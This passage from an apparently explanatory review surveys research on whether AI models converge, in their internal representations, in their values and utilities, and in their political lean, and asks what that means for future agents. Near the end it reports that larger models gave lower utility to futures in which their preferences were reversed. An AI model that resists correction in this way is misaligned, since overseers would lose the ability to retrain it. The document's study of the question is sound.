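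Gröger and colleagues identified two reasons why larger networks can score higher without being more alike. One is width, the number of values in each vector. If two networks produced only independent random numbers, their CKA would be about *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the width. For 1,024 items, that is 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. Real networks' vectors are not random, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with width. The nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this problem, because the score expected by chance depends on the number of neighbours and items, not on width.

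The other reason is that deeper networks have more layers to compare. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the best score. A 12-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model have 384 pairs of layers, while the same vision model and an 80-layer language model have 960. The best of 960 random scores is usually higher than the best of 384.

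To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had a random one, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times to find the range of scores that unrelated data produce. They set the new zero at the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded and rescaled the scores above it. If the observed score is 0.40 and this threshold is 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.14.

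Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison from 2024 with 204 pairs of models. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they concluded that the trend had largely disappeared. For another measure of overall layout, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. The networks agreed on which items were neighbours but not on the distances between them. The same pattern appeared between language models and video models, provided that the video models were large enough.

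They therefore proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs they represent as near each other. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but not zero, so the data do not rule out some growth in overall similarity. The shuffling test shows only whether two networks are related, not why, and shared training data would produce a positive result as easily as a shared reality would.

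### More pictures, less agreement

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questioned whether the surviving agreement is local. In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection. If only a few of the pictures show vehicles, any two networks that can recognise a vehicle will choose the same neighbours for a vehicle picture.

Suppose two networks agree perfectly on how to sort a collection of pictures into 100 categories of 11, but not at all on which pictures within a category are most alike. Each picture has ten others in its category, so both networks pick the same ten nearest neighbours and the score is 1. If the collection grows a thousandfold, to 11,000 pictures in each category, each network still picks ten neighbours from the right category, but the two rarely pick the same ones, and the score falls to about 0.001.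 If each network instead picks the nearest 1% of the collection, it selects nearly the whole category, and the score returns to nearly 1.

This is close to what Koepke and colleagues found. They compared OpenLLaMA with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions. With 1,024 items the score was 0.135. When they searched for neighbours of the same items among 15 million images and captions from the web, it was 0.008, or fewer than one match in a hundred. When they instead set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, so the two networks remain related. But they mostly share broad categories, and differ in which items they place closest together within a category. For a photograph of a car, for example, the nearest neighbours in a vision model may be cars in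 the same pose, while those in a language model are captions that name the same make.

Networks of the same kind kept agreeing as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues found that two sizes of OpenLLaMA gave an item the same nearest neighbour about 60% of the time, whether the collection had a thousand items or a million. Agreement between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 35% and 45%. So the decline in agreement between text and image models is not just a result of the test becoming harder. The OpenLLaMA and DINOv2 pairs are closely related, though, and would probably agree even if networks had no general tendency to converge. DINOv2 and CLIP, which was trained by a different method, are a better control. They agreed less than the closely related pairs, but their agreement was much steadier than that between text and image models.

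Poor captions might also explain the decline, since many Wikipedia captions barely describe the picture. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write new captions of about 500 words for the million images. Scores were higher with the new captions but still fell as the collection grew.

With a million items, better language models no longer matched the vision model more closely when agreement was measured on the ten nearest neighbours, but they still did on the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues then tested 55 language models, including many newer ones, on the original 1,024 items. When ability was measured by tests of science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average agreement would have. Agreement had levelled off even though the language models had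 improved. When ability was measured in two ways closer to ordinary text prediction, the old trend partly continued. The vision models in this test were fixed, and better ones might have raised the level at which agreement stopped rising.

### What text and image networks share

To find out what text and image networks agree on, Koepke and colleagues tested them on ImageNet, whose pictures have category labels. Alongside CKA, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items from most to least similar in each network and checks whether the rankings match. Two vision models usually agreed closely, with RSA scores of about 0.82 to 0.95. Measured by CKA, text and image networks agreed 83–92% as well as vision models agreed with one another, but measured by RSA, they agreed only 51–58% as well.

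The difference arises because CKA depends mainly on a few broad distinctions. In one pair of models, the three strongest directions of variation accounted for 80% of the CKA score. Keeping only those three gave an RSA score of 0.75, and restoring the rest lowered it to 0.55. Each network used the restored detail consistently, so it was not noise, but the text and image networks organised it differently.

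Agreement rose as captions became more detailed but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, still well below the agreement between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues infer that the gap comes from how the networks arrange information, not from a lack of it. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world.

The division between shared categories and unshared detail is less clear than it sounds. Within a single category, agreement between text and image networks was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models, about the same proportion as for category averages. The result was weakest when all pairs were ranked together.

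These results also qualify the conclusion by Gröger and colleagues. CKA between text and image networks on the original 1,024 pictures, corrected for chance, rose from 0.66 to 0.82 as Gemini's captions lengthened. The networks' overall layouts are clearly related even after the correction, but the correction removed most of the evidence that the networks become more alike as language models improve.

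### Networks before training

High similarity between two trained networks is evidence of learning only if untrained networks score lower. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, checked this with 14 language models from eight families and 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA between models was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. A similarity score based on five nearest neighbours also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435.

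The length of the vectors may have inflated the CKA figures. With 800 problems and 4,096 numbers per vector, a common size for such models, random numbers would give a CKA of about 0.84. But chance would give a nearest-neighbour score below 0.01, so the untrained networks really did have similar neighbours. This is probably because a network with random weights still passes on information about its input, so two questions that share most of their words tend to produce similar numbers whatever the weights are. Usama and Chang also point to features the models share because they are all transformers.

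They conclude that training makes networks less alike than they were at the start. The drop they report is less certain than the high similarity before training, because other analyses in the same paper put trained models between 0.83 and 0.90. An initial drop also doesn't refute Huh and colleagues' claim that strong trained models are more alike than weak ones. But the high baseline does show that a high score between two language models reading the same text is little evidence of what they have learned.

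Usama and Chang also compared problems that few models solved with problems that most solved. CKA was higher on the hard problems (0.897) than on the easy ones (0.830), which is the opposite of what we would expect if networks become alike by finding the same good solution. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The researchers suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, while questions about science or common sense can be answered in many ways. They acknowledge that they devised this explanation after seeing the results, but it fits the idea that networks converge on shared solutions, which predicts the most similarity where few solutions work.

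In most models, similarity also seemed to fall from 0.875 in the layers before the model's answer appears to be determined to 0.274 in the layers after. This suggests that language models process questions similarly but compute their answers differently. But the paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another analysis, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

### Translating without a dictionary

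Other researchers have looked for convergence by trying to translate between the internal representations of different networks. A translation is easy to learn from matched examples, such as pictures with their captions, but the matches supply much of the information, so translating without matched examples is more impressive.

Two maps of the same cities, with the names removed and one map turned on its side, can be matched by the pattern of dots, but only if the layouts are the same and the pattern is not symmetrical. Researchers can match two networks' embeddings in a similar way. They train one function to convert the first network's vectors into the second's and another to convert them back. The training favors functions that return each vector nearly unchanged and produce converted vectors that, as a group, resemble the second network's own. Jha and colleagues (2025) used this kind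 of training to translate between embedding spaces without paired data.

Moschella and colleagues described each item by its similarity to a fixed set of reference items instead of by its position in one network. This let them connect the part of one network that reads English to the part of another trained on French, without training a connector between them. Huh and colleagues cite this as early evidence for their hypothesis.

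Both methods need the two networks to have similar layouts, though a shared broad layout may be enough. Koepke and colleagues point out that such results come from restricted settings and do not carry over to ordinary collections of images and text. For instance, one experiment that matched pictures to words without paired examples used image collections with only 100 categories. Two networks trained on text probably learned from much of the same text, so successful translation between them does little to rule out a shared cause.

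### Models that predict what happens next

A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built several for five simulated tasks, such as steering a point through a maze or pushing an object into place. Each world model combined an existing vision network, whose weights stayed fixed, with a new transformer trained to predict the next scene. The vision networks were DINOv2 in four sizes, SigLIP (trained on pictures with captions), MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures) and a ResNet.

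At the start of training, the new transformers were usually less alike than the vision networks that supplied their input. By the tenth round they had often become more alike again, especially where the vision networks were transformers. They had not simply returned to copying their vision networks, which suggests that training on the same prediction task made them more alike. After longer training, though, similarity sometimes fell or levelled off.

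The researchers also stitched these models together, taking the first three layers of the predictor from one and the last three from another. The table shows how often the combined model completed two of the tasks. On their own, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models solved the maze every time and the wall task about nine times out of ten.

| First half | Second half | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
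| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

In the maze task, one model could use much of what another had learned. The wall results are much less consistent, and MAE was also the weakest of the three on that task before stitching. Because all the predictors had the same design and learned from the same simulated worlds, the experiment is closer to a test of whether one task can make networks with different inputs alike than of whether independently developed networks become alike.

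Models built on ResNet never converged with the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference in design. But the ResNet models also performed worst on four of the five tasks, so poor performance could equally explain the lack of convergence, as Huh and colleagues would predict.

### Comparisons with the brain

The human brain is a capable system that did not descend from a transformer. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans of people reading, listening or watching films. In most of the studies, researchers gave the same material to people and to a model, then fitted a formula to predict activity in each part of the brain from the model's internal signals. More accurate predictions give a higher "brain score".

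Only some of the studies tested what the Platonic hypothesis predicts. Five looked at the size or design of models, and seven compared models trained on several kinds of data, such as text and images, with models trained on one. Larger models tended to predict brain activity more accurately, though not in every study, and models trained on several kinds of data usually had an advantage. López-Cardona and colleagues take this as support for the Platonic hypothesis but acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed once they accounted for vector length. A longer vector gives the formula more numbers to fit, which is a version of the width problem that Gröger and colleagues found in CKA. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100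 million words, roughly what a child might hear, already matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. If that is right, most of the match does not depend on the scale that is supposed to drive convergence.

A brain score also shows only that a model contains information that varies with brain activity, not that the two organise it in the same way. The formula can give any weight to each part of the model's signal, so it can leave out the parts that don't match brain activity. Language models learn from text that human brains produced, so a resemblance to the brain may come from the training data.

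### How much shared data and design could explain

The evidence from 2024 holds up best as a claim about broad categories. Networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images sort the world into similar large groups far more often than chance would predict, and this remains true after correcting for size and testing on much larger collections. There is little evidence that they are approaching one complete representation, or that each new generation of language models brings them closer to it. The claim is strongest for text and still images. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement also fell with larger collections for video and sound, and that in small collections better language models matched a video model only slightly better and an audio model no better. Results from the materials models from Imperial College London suggest that convergence may go further when physics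 determines the right answer, although those models may share a source of training data.

Shared design can explain much of the likeness between two language models, since the untrained ones were already alike, but it poorly explains the match between text and image networks. A caption and its picture share only their subject, so nothing would lead two untrained networks to group them in the same way. Shared design may still affect which groupings trained networks learn. Most of the vision models in these comparisons were transformers, as were the language models, and the ResNet results can't separate the effect of design from that of skill.

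Shared data is harder to exclude as an explanation. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so it didn't copy its categories from text. But people took the photographs and wrote the text, so both kinds of network could have learned the same human way of dividing up the world. Ramidi and Scharp think this is where the shared structure comes from. Usama and Chang cite Zeyu Li and colleagues (2025), who identified overlap in training data and tasks as causes of similarity between networks. Captions clearly have an effect too. CLIP, which was trained on them, matched language models better than other vision models did, and lost some of that advantage when its developers retrained it on labelled pictures.

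Shared ancestry also affects the benchmark researchers use to judge how well text and image models match. When Koepke and colleagues measured agreement among models of the same type, their pairs included the vision model DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3, and two sizes of the language model OpenLLaMA. Related models like these agree partly because they share training methods and data. Some of the shortfall between text and image models may therefore come from their lack of shared ancestry rather than from the difference between words and pictures. A fairer comparison would use vision models from unconnected developers, trained on separate collections of pictures.

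## Tests of whether models' values and goals are becoming alike

Two systems can share an accurate picture of the world and still pursue different goals, so measurements inside networks don't show whether models favour the same outcomes. Similarity of goals is the most relevant kind for future agents, because competing agents with the same abilities but different goals would still work towards different futures. If they all had the same goals, it would matter much less who built them or how. Researchers have studied this kind of similarity least directly. Most tests ask models to choose between described outcomes or fill in questionnaires written for people, and few observe what a model pursues over a long task.

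### Fitting a ranking to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. They asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only the answers A and B. They usually sent each prompt ten times, and repeated it with the options swapped because some models keep choosing the same letter when they have no clear preference. The list allows almost 125,000 pairs, so they concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in value or that they had seldom compared.

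They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce the choices. In the Thurstonian model, which they borrowed from psychology, the value a chooser gives an outcome varies a little each time around an average *μ*, with variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ is the function that turned ability and difficulty into a probability in the analysis of test questions.

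Suppose a model chooses the discovery of a new species over a kayak in 76 of 100 trials, and a fall in poverty over the new species equally often. If every variance is 1, as in the simpler version that *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses, 76% corresponds to a gap of 1 between two options, because Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76. If the kayak is set at 0, the new species is at 1 and the fall in poverty is at 2. The model should then prefer the fall in poverty to the kayak Φ(2/√2) ≈ 92% of the time, a comparison that wasn't used in the fitting. One ranking describes the model's choices well if the observed rate is close to 92%, but not if it is only 60%.

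Mazeika and colleagues found that such predictions became more accurate as models grew. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in less than 1% of three-way comparisons, for example by preferring the kayak to the species, the species to the fall in poverty, and the fall in poverty to the kayak. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting on seven newer models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of choices held back from the fitting. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that models' inconsistencies are too regular to be random slips around one ranking, even with the prompt and the order of options fixed. A single list of utilities therefore summarizes a model's choices well but misses some regular patterns.

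### The claim that larger models value the same things

Mazeika and colleagues compared pairs of models by treating each model's utilities as a vector and taking the cosine between the two vectors. In the example, the utilities centred on zero are −1 for the kayak, 0 for the species and 1 for the fall in poverty. A second model that ranked the species above the fall in poverty might have utilities of −1, 1 and 0. Both models rank the kayak last but differ on which outcome is best, and their cosine is 0.5.

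The cosine rose substantially with models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the trend held across model families. Mazeika and colleagues call this "utility convergence". They suspect the cause is pretraining on overlapping data, which would fit the shared-cause explanation.

Part of the rise could come from cleaner measurements. If small models answer erratically, their fitted utilities contain more noise, which lowers the measured similarity between models. Suppose any two models' underlying preferences have a correlation of 0.8. If half the variation in each model's measured utilities is noise, the measured correlation will be about 0.4. If only 5% is noise, it will be 0.76, even though the underlying preferences are the same. Going from no settled preferences to the same preferences is still a kind of convergence, but it differs from models giving up distinct values.

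The choice of outcomes also affects the result. Almost anyone would rank a fall in poverty above an asteroid strike, so even unconnected systems would agree on much of the list. Contested questions are a better test. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to 150 proposals for American policy and found the models tightly clustered. They also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various politicians. The utilities of its simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of its Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The method can therefore detect sharp disagreement, at least as one model imagines it, but the models themselves showed little.

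*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports even closer agreement among ten leading models. In their responses to 3,000 everyday dilemmas, every pair had a correlation of at least 0.99 in how they favoured ten broad values. But 47 human participants matched the models just as closely, so the test can't show that the models are unusually alike. The models' questionnaire answers about their values had a correlation of only 0.32 with the values they favoured in the dilemmas, compared with 0.41 for the people.

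A much larger comparison with humans points towards convergence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with answers from about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the range of human values, and commercial models with unpublished weights clustered most tightly. Most models were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. However, the clustering appears on a map that reduces ten dimensions to two, which can distort distances. The models also differed in their leading value, which was achievement for Claude Opus 4.6, stimulation for GPT-4.1 and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models may differ from people in similar ways without having the same priorities.

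### Whether the answers hold still

Comparisons of models' values mean little if their answers change with the form of the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models from five companies 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

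Khan and colleagues also tested the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked the model to compare lives in 11 countries. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair when they added a neutral fifth point.

The method Mazeika and colleagues used can turn a slight preference into a large exchange rate between lives. For each country, they fitted a curve in which the utility of saving *N* lives is *a* ln *N* + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is *e*^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference between their values of *b*. Suppose a model chooses to save Japanese lives over an equal number of American lives 57% of the time, which implies a Δ*b* of about 0.25. If *a* is 0.5, one Japanese life is worth about 1.6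 American lives. If *a* is 0.1, because the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices, the same preference makes one Japanese life worth about 12 American lives.

The neutral option doesn't settle which answer shows the model's real preference. Developers train models to say that all lives are equal, so a model might choose the middle point and still lean one way when it has to allocate something scarce. Khan and colleagues also tested only one model on this point, and averaged its ratings without calculating exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same when the prompts were translated into six other languages, rephrased, given relabelled options or surrounded with unrelated software logs.

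Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that these checks never change the task the model is performing. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, while each model wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no such task. Across 50 outcomes, the order of broad categories stayed mostly the same, but rankings within categories changed substantially, and the typical rate of exchange between outcomes shifted by a factor of 2.47. When ranking countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least, so greater ability did not bring fixed values.

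The task also shifted different models' answers in the same direction. On questions such as which country has better vibes, all five models favoured poorer countries more when writing a video script and richer countries more when they had no writing task. Models can therefore look alike partly because a researcher puts them all in the same situation. The work by Trhlik and colleagues is much stronger evidence of convergence on coarse priorities, such as which kinds of outcome matter most, than on the finer trade-offs an agent would make in practice.

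### Differences between makers' models

Models may reveal different priorities when two good principles conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) sampled 150,000 pairs from 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in Claude's conversations, and had models write requests in which the two values conflicted. One request asked for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats. Five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 responded to the requests, and Claude 4 Opus rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each response favoured each value.

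At least two of the 12 models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of some 300,000 scenarios. Even rare disagreement within each pair could produce a count that high, because 12 models make 66 pairs. If each pair disagreed in only 2% of scenarios, independently of the others, at least one pair would disagree in 1 − 0.98⁶⁶ ≈ 74% of them, which is about the share observed. Most of the models diverged in more than 70,000 scenarios, which is stronger evidence that they differ. Neither count shows how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke disagreement and Claude models wrote about two thirds of them.

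The models' priorities differed partly by maker. Ethical responsibility appeared more often in Claude models' responses, efficiency in OpenAI's, and emotional depth in Gemini's and Grok's. When a user asked for code to finish a programming assignment due the next day, three Claude models offered to teach the user instead. When an undecided voter asked whom to choose for president, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. The five Claude models date from March 2024 to May 2025, so at least some of Anthropic's priorities lasted through several releases.

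Models also differ on standard moral dilemmas. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested them on cases where personally harming someone brings about a better overall result. Alibaba's QwQ endorsed causing the harm most, with an average rating of 3.56, and GPT-4.1 endorsed it least, at 2.66.

Newer models still have recognisable habits. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes GPT models as hedging their claims and pointing out gaps instead of inventing details, Gemini as inventing named sources and quotations in news articles, and Claude as treating opposing views charitably and writing with dry wit. Most of these differences are stylistic, but inventing sources is closer to a difference in honesty.

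The study also found Claude's dry wit in two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but far less often in their predecessors. That would be consistent with the newer models having been trained on Claude's outputs, but the language models that judged the texts may attribute unfamiliar writing to a lab whose style they can recognize.

### Chinese, American and European models

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, which suggests that models don't take their values mainly from their makers' countries. Prompting them in Chinese, or telling them to answer as a Chinese person, reduced this tendency only slightly.

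Models from different countries also cluster on general political tests. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and one from the French company Mistral, on the Political Compass, a questionnaire with economic and social axes. Each model took the test in English, Spanish and French. All were left of centre on the economic axis in every language, and 14 of the 15 results were on the libertarian side of the social axis. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models lean further towards the libertarian left in every model family it tested, which resembles utility convergence.

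The agreement breaks down on issues where a model's maker or its government has a stake. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, many of them regional disputes. The model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, consistently supported the Chinese government, while most of the others took the opposite side. Grok is the other common exception. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses political role-play, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Grok averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much that the average was not reliably different from zero.

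Models may behave differently in practice from how they answer general questions, as the title of *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) suggests. That paper contrasts the many findings that models share a libertarian-left position with two studies which found that Chinese models favour centralised government and Western models favour liberal democracy. These findings are compatible if companies adjust their models only on the subjects they care about.

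### Changes between releases

Differences between companies' models matter less for predicting future agents if they disappear when a company releases its next model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used the same scripted conversations about abortion to test Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Other researchers can't repeat the Grok 3 test because xAI has withdrawn that model.

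*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored successive models on how evenly they treat matching requests from opposite political sides. The table gives average scores for selected releases.

| Maker | Earlier release | Highest-scoring release | Latest release tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4: 40.8% | GPT-5: 64.7% | GPT-5.5: 57.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus: 36.5% | Claude Opus 4.7: 51.8% | Claude Opus 4.7: 51.8% |
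| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 62.7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 62.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 56.6% |
| xAI | Grok 3: 54.4% | Grok 4.1 Fast: 67.5% | Grok 4.3: 48.4% |

The latest models from the four companies score within 9 points of one another, while xAI's own releases differ by up to 19. OpenAI's score fell to 43.0% with GPT-5.2 before it recovered. These scores don't suggest that each company's models have a fixed level of even-handedness, or that all four companies are steadily approaching the same level. They also don't measure which side a model favours.

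Successive models can differ in how they respond to prompts as well as in the positions they take. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 at the same size. Gemma 3 responded more strongly when the prompt described the user's politics, but was no more sensitive to politically loaded terms in multiple-choice questions. Google changed several stages of training between the two, so the comparison can't show which change caused the difference.

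### Chosen and inherited values

A model's maker chooses some of its values by writing them into guidelines, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, and training the model to follow them. The model inherits other values from the text it learned from, or from another model's output, without anyone deciding that it should have them.

Researchers can rarely tell from behaviour alone whether makers chose their models' values deliberately. Zhang and colleagues say that the consistent differences between makers could come from pretraining data, later training or the guidelines. Models did not group by maker on every value, however. Some expressed "business effectiveness" 4.5 times as often as others, but the differences did not follow company lines. The researchers suspect that makers give less thought to such values, which would suggest that makers at least partly chose the clearer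 differences on other values.

Written guidelines don't fully determine a model's choices. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, and any two of the models agreed only about 70% of the time. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang. Gemini judged a refusal consistent with the guidelines, and Claude did not. Two companies could therefore adopt the same document and produce models with different priorities.

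Chinese models seem to have inherited their American lean, since Chinese companies have no obvious reason to choose it. It could come from English-language web text or from training on the output of American models. The source of DeepSeek's support for the Chinese government is less clear. The company may have trained for it, but changing the prompt's language shifted models' stances more than any other method in that study, which suggests that the pretraining text also matters.

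If companies changed their minds, the values they chose for their models would change first, because a company can rewrite its guidelines and train the next release to follow them. Differences between companies' models could therefore disappear within a few releases if customers or regulators wanted one standard character, or grow if customers wanted variety. Values inherited from training text would persist by default, because a company has to notice a shared leaning before it can decide to remove it. A new company's models would probably acquire the same leaning if they were trained on the same text.

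Values that persist by default can still be changed. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 choices to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political lean visibly shrank. The new questions drew on the same list of outcomes as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show how deep the change went. *Do LLMs Have Values?* similarly found that prompts could shift some values but that the most persistent ones required changes to a model's weights, which developers make routinely but most users can't.

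Values that developers choose for a model could persist after the developers stop wanting them if models help to train their successors, through the examples and grades they supply or through subliminal learning. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. They stress that this doesn't show that current models resist such changes, and the finding relies on the forced-choice method that Khan and colleagues criticised.

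## Reasoning from present systems to future agents

Almost all the evidence about likeness comes from models that companies have released since 2020. To treat it as a forecast, one has to carry it over to agents that compete on their own account and may pick what replaces them. That takes four claims:

- present systems are more alike than chance and the difficulty of their tasks explain;
- whatever makes them alike will persist;
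- the likeness concerns traits that will matter in the long run;
- selection among future agents will strengthen the likeness.

If each claim had a 70% chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance that all four are true would be about 24%. Even if one were false, future agents might still be alike, because strong enough selection could make agents uniform from a varied start. In that case, the similarity of today's models wouldn't help predict the similarity of future agents.

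### What the correction for difficulty removes

Present AI systems are unusually alike in some ways. Jo and colleagues found that some agreement on wrong answers remained after they controlled for question difficulty, and Tieman and Markou found the same after controlling for tempting wrong options. Networks trained on text and networks trained on pictures also share broad categories far more often than expected by chance.

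Agreement beyond what task difficulty explains is weaker evidence for future convergence than it seems. Researchers correct for difficulty to isolate agreement that comes from shared parts, but the correction also removes agreement that arises because a task has only one good solution. For example, two pocket calculators from unconnected factories give the same answer to every sum. Their excess agreement is zero, yet future calculators will still agree. A large excess therefore points mainly to shared causes, which may not last, and the corrected figures leave out most of the agreement that is most likely to persist.

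### How long the causes will last

| Cause of likeness | What it makes alike | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| A shared parent model | Particular mistakes and turns of phrase | Developers moving to a new parent, as they did when they left BERT |
| Training on a rival's output | Manner and some preferences | Tighter defences, or followers catching up with the leader |
| The transformer and the chips that suit it | What networks learn easily | A better design, or different chips |
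| Human writing and pictures | Categories, values and popular errors | Agents that learn mostly from their own instruments and experience |
| Logic, mathematics and physics | Correct answers | Nothing |

The parent models that many systems share have already changed within a few years, and the transformer architecture is nine years old. It is harder to predict how long human writing will influence models. Models already learn from one another's output and from trial and error, so each new model may learn less directly from people. But the models that supply this output learned from human writing themselves, so its influence could last long after developers stop training on it directly.

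In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) examine a similar inference about people. They doubt that the widespread desire for health, wealth and freedom today shows that human values are close to agreement. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so people with different purposes agree on wanting it while it is scarce. Once technology makes such goods plentiful, people turn to the purposes themselves. Someone who values only pleasure might then want unbroken bliss with hardly any wishes left, while someone who values having their wishes fulfilled would see that as a loss.

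They add that people have done little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after 10 metres, but not after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, the gap between them grows from 17 centimetres to nearly 3 kilometres. The agreement between today's models on which broad kinds of outcome matter most may be like the walkers' closeness after 10 metres, and may not last with further reflection.

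Some agreement also comes from conformity. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon Church, which renounced polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government. Companies likewise train assistants to please a wide public and stay out of trouble, and an agent that answered to nobody would not face that pressure. But most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of polygamy, and an agent trained to conform might likewise keep its trained values after the pressure has gone, and pass them on.

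### Abilities, means and goals

Even a lasting likeness among AI systems would matter little for the distant future if it concerned the wrong traits. What an agent brings about depends on both its abilities and its goals, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that one is a poor guide to the other. His orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that, with some exceptions, an agent at any level of intelligence could have any final goal (a goal it pursues for its own sake).

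A chess program illustrates Bostrom's idea that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. The program scores the positions it could reach and chooses moves that lead toward the highest score. If a programmer reverses the scoring, the same program becomes about as skilled at losing as it was at winning, with the same knowledge of the game. If Bostrom is right, neither rising ability nor increasingly similar representations imply increasingly similar goals.

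The orthogonality thesis is hard to use as a forecast mainly because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Training shapes both a model's knowledge and its preferences, so models could acquire similar preferences as they become more capable, as Mazeika and colleagues reported.

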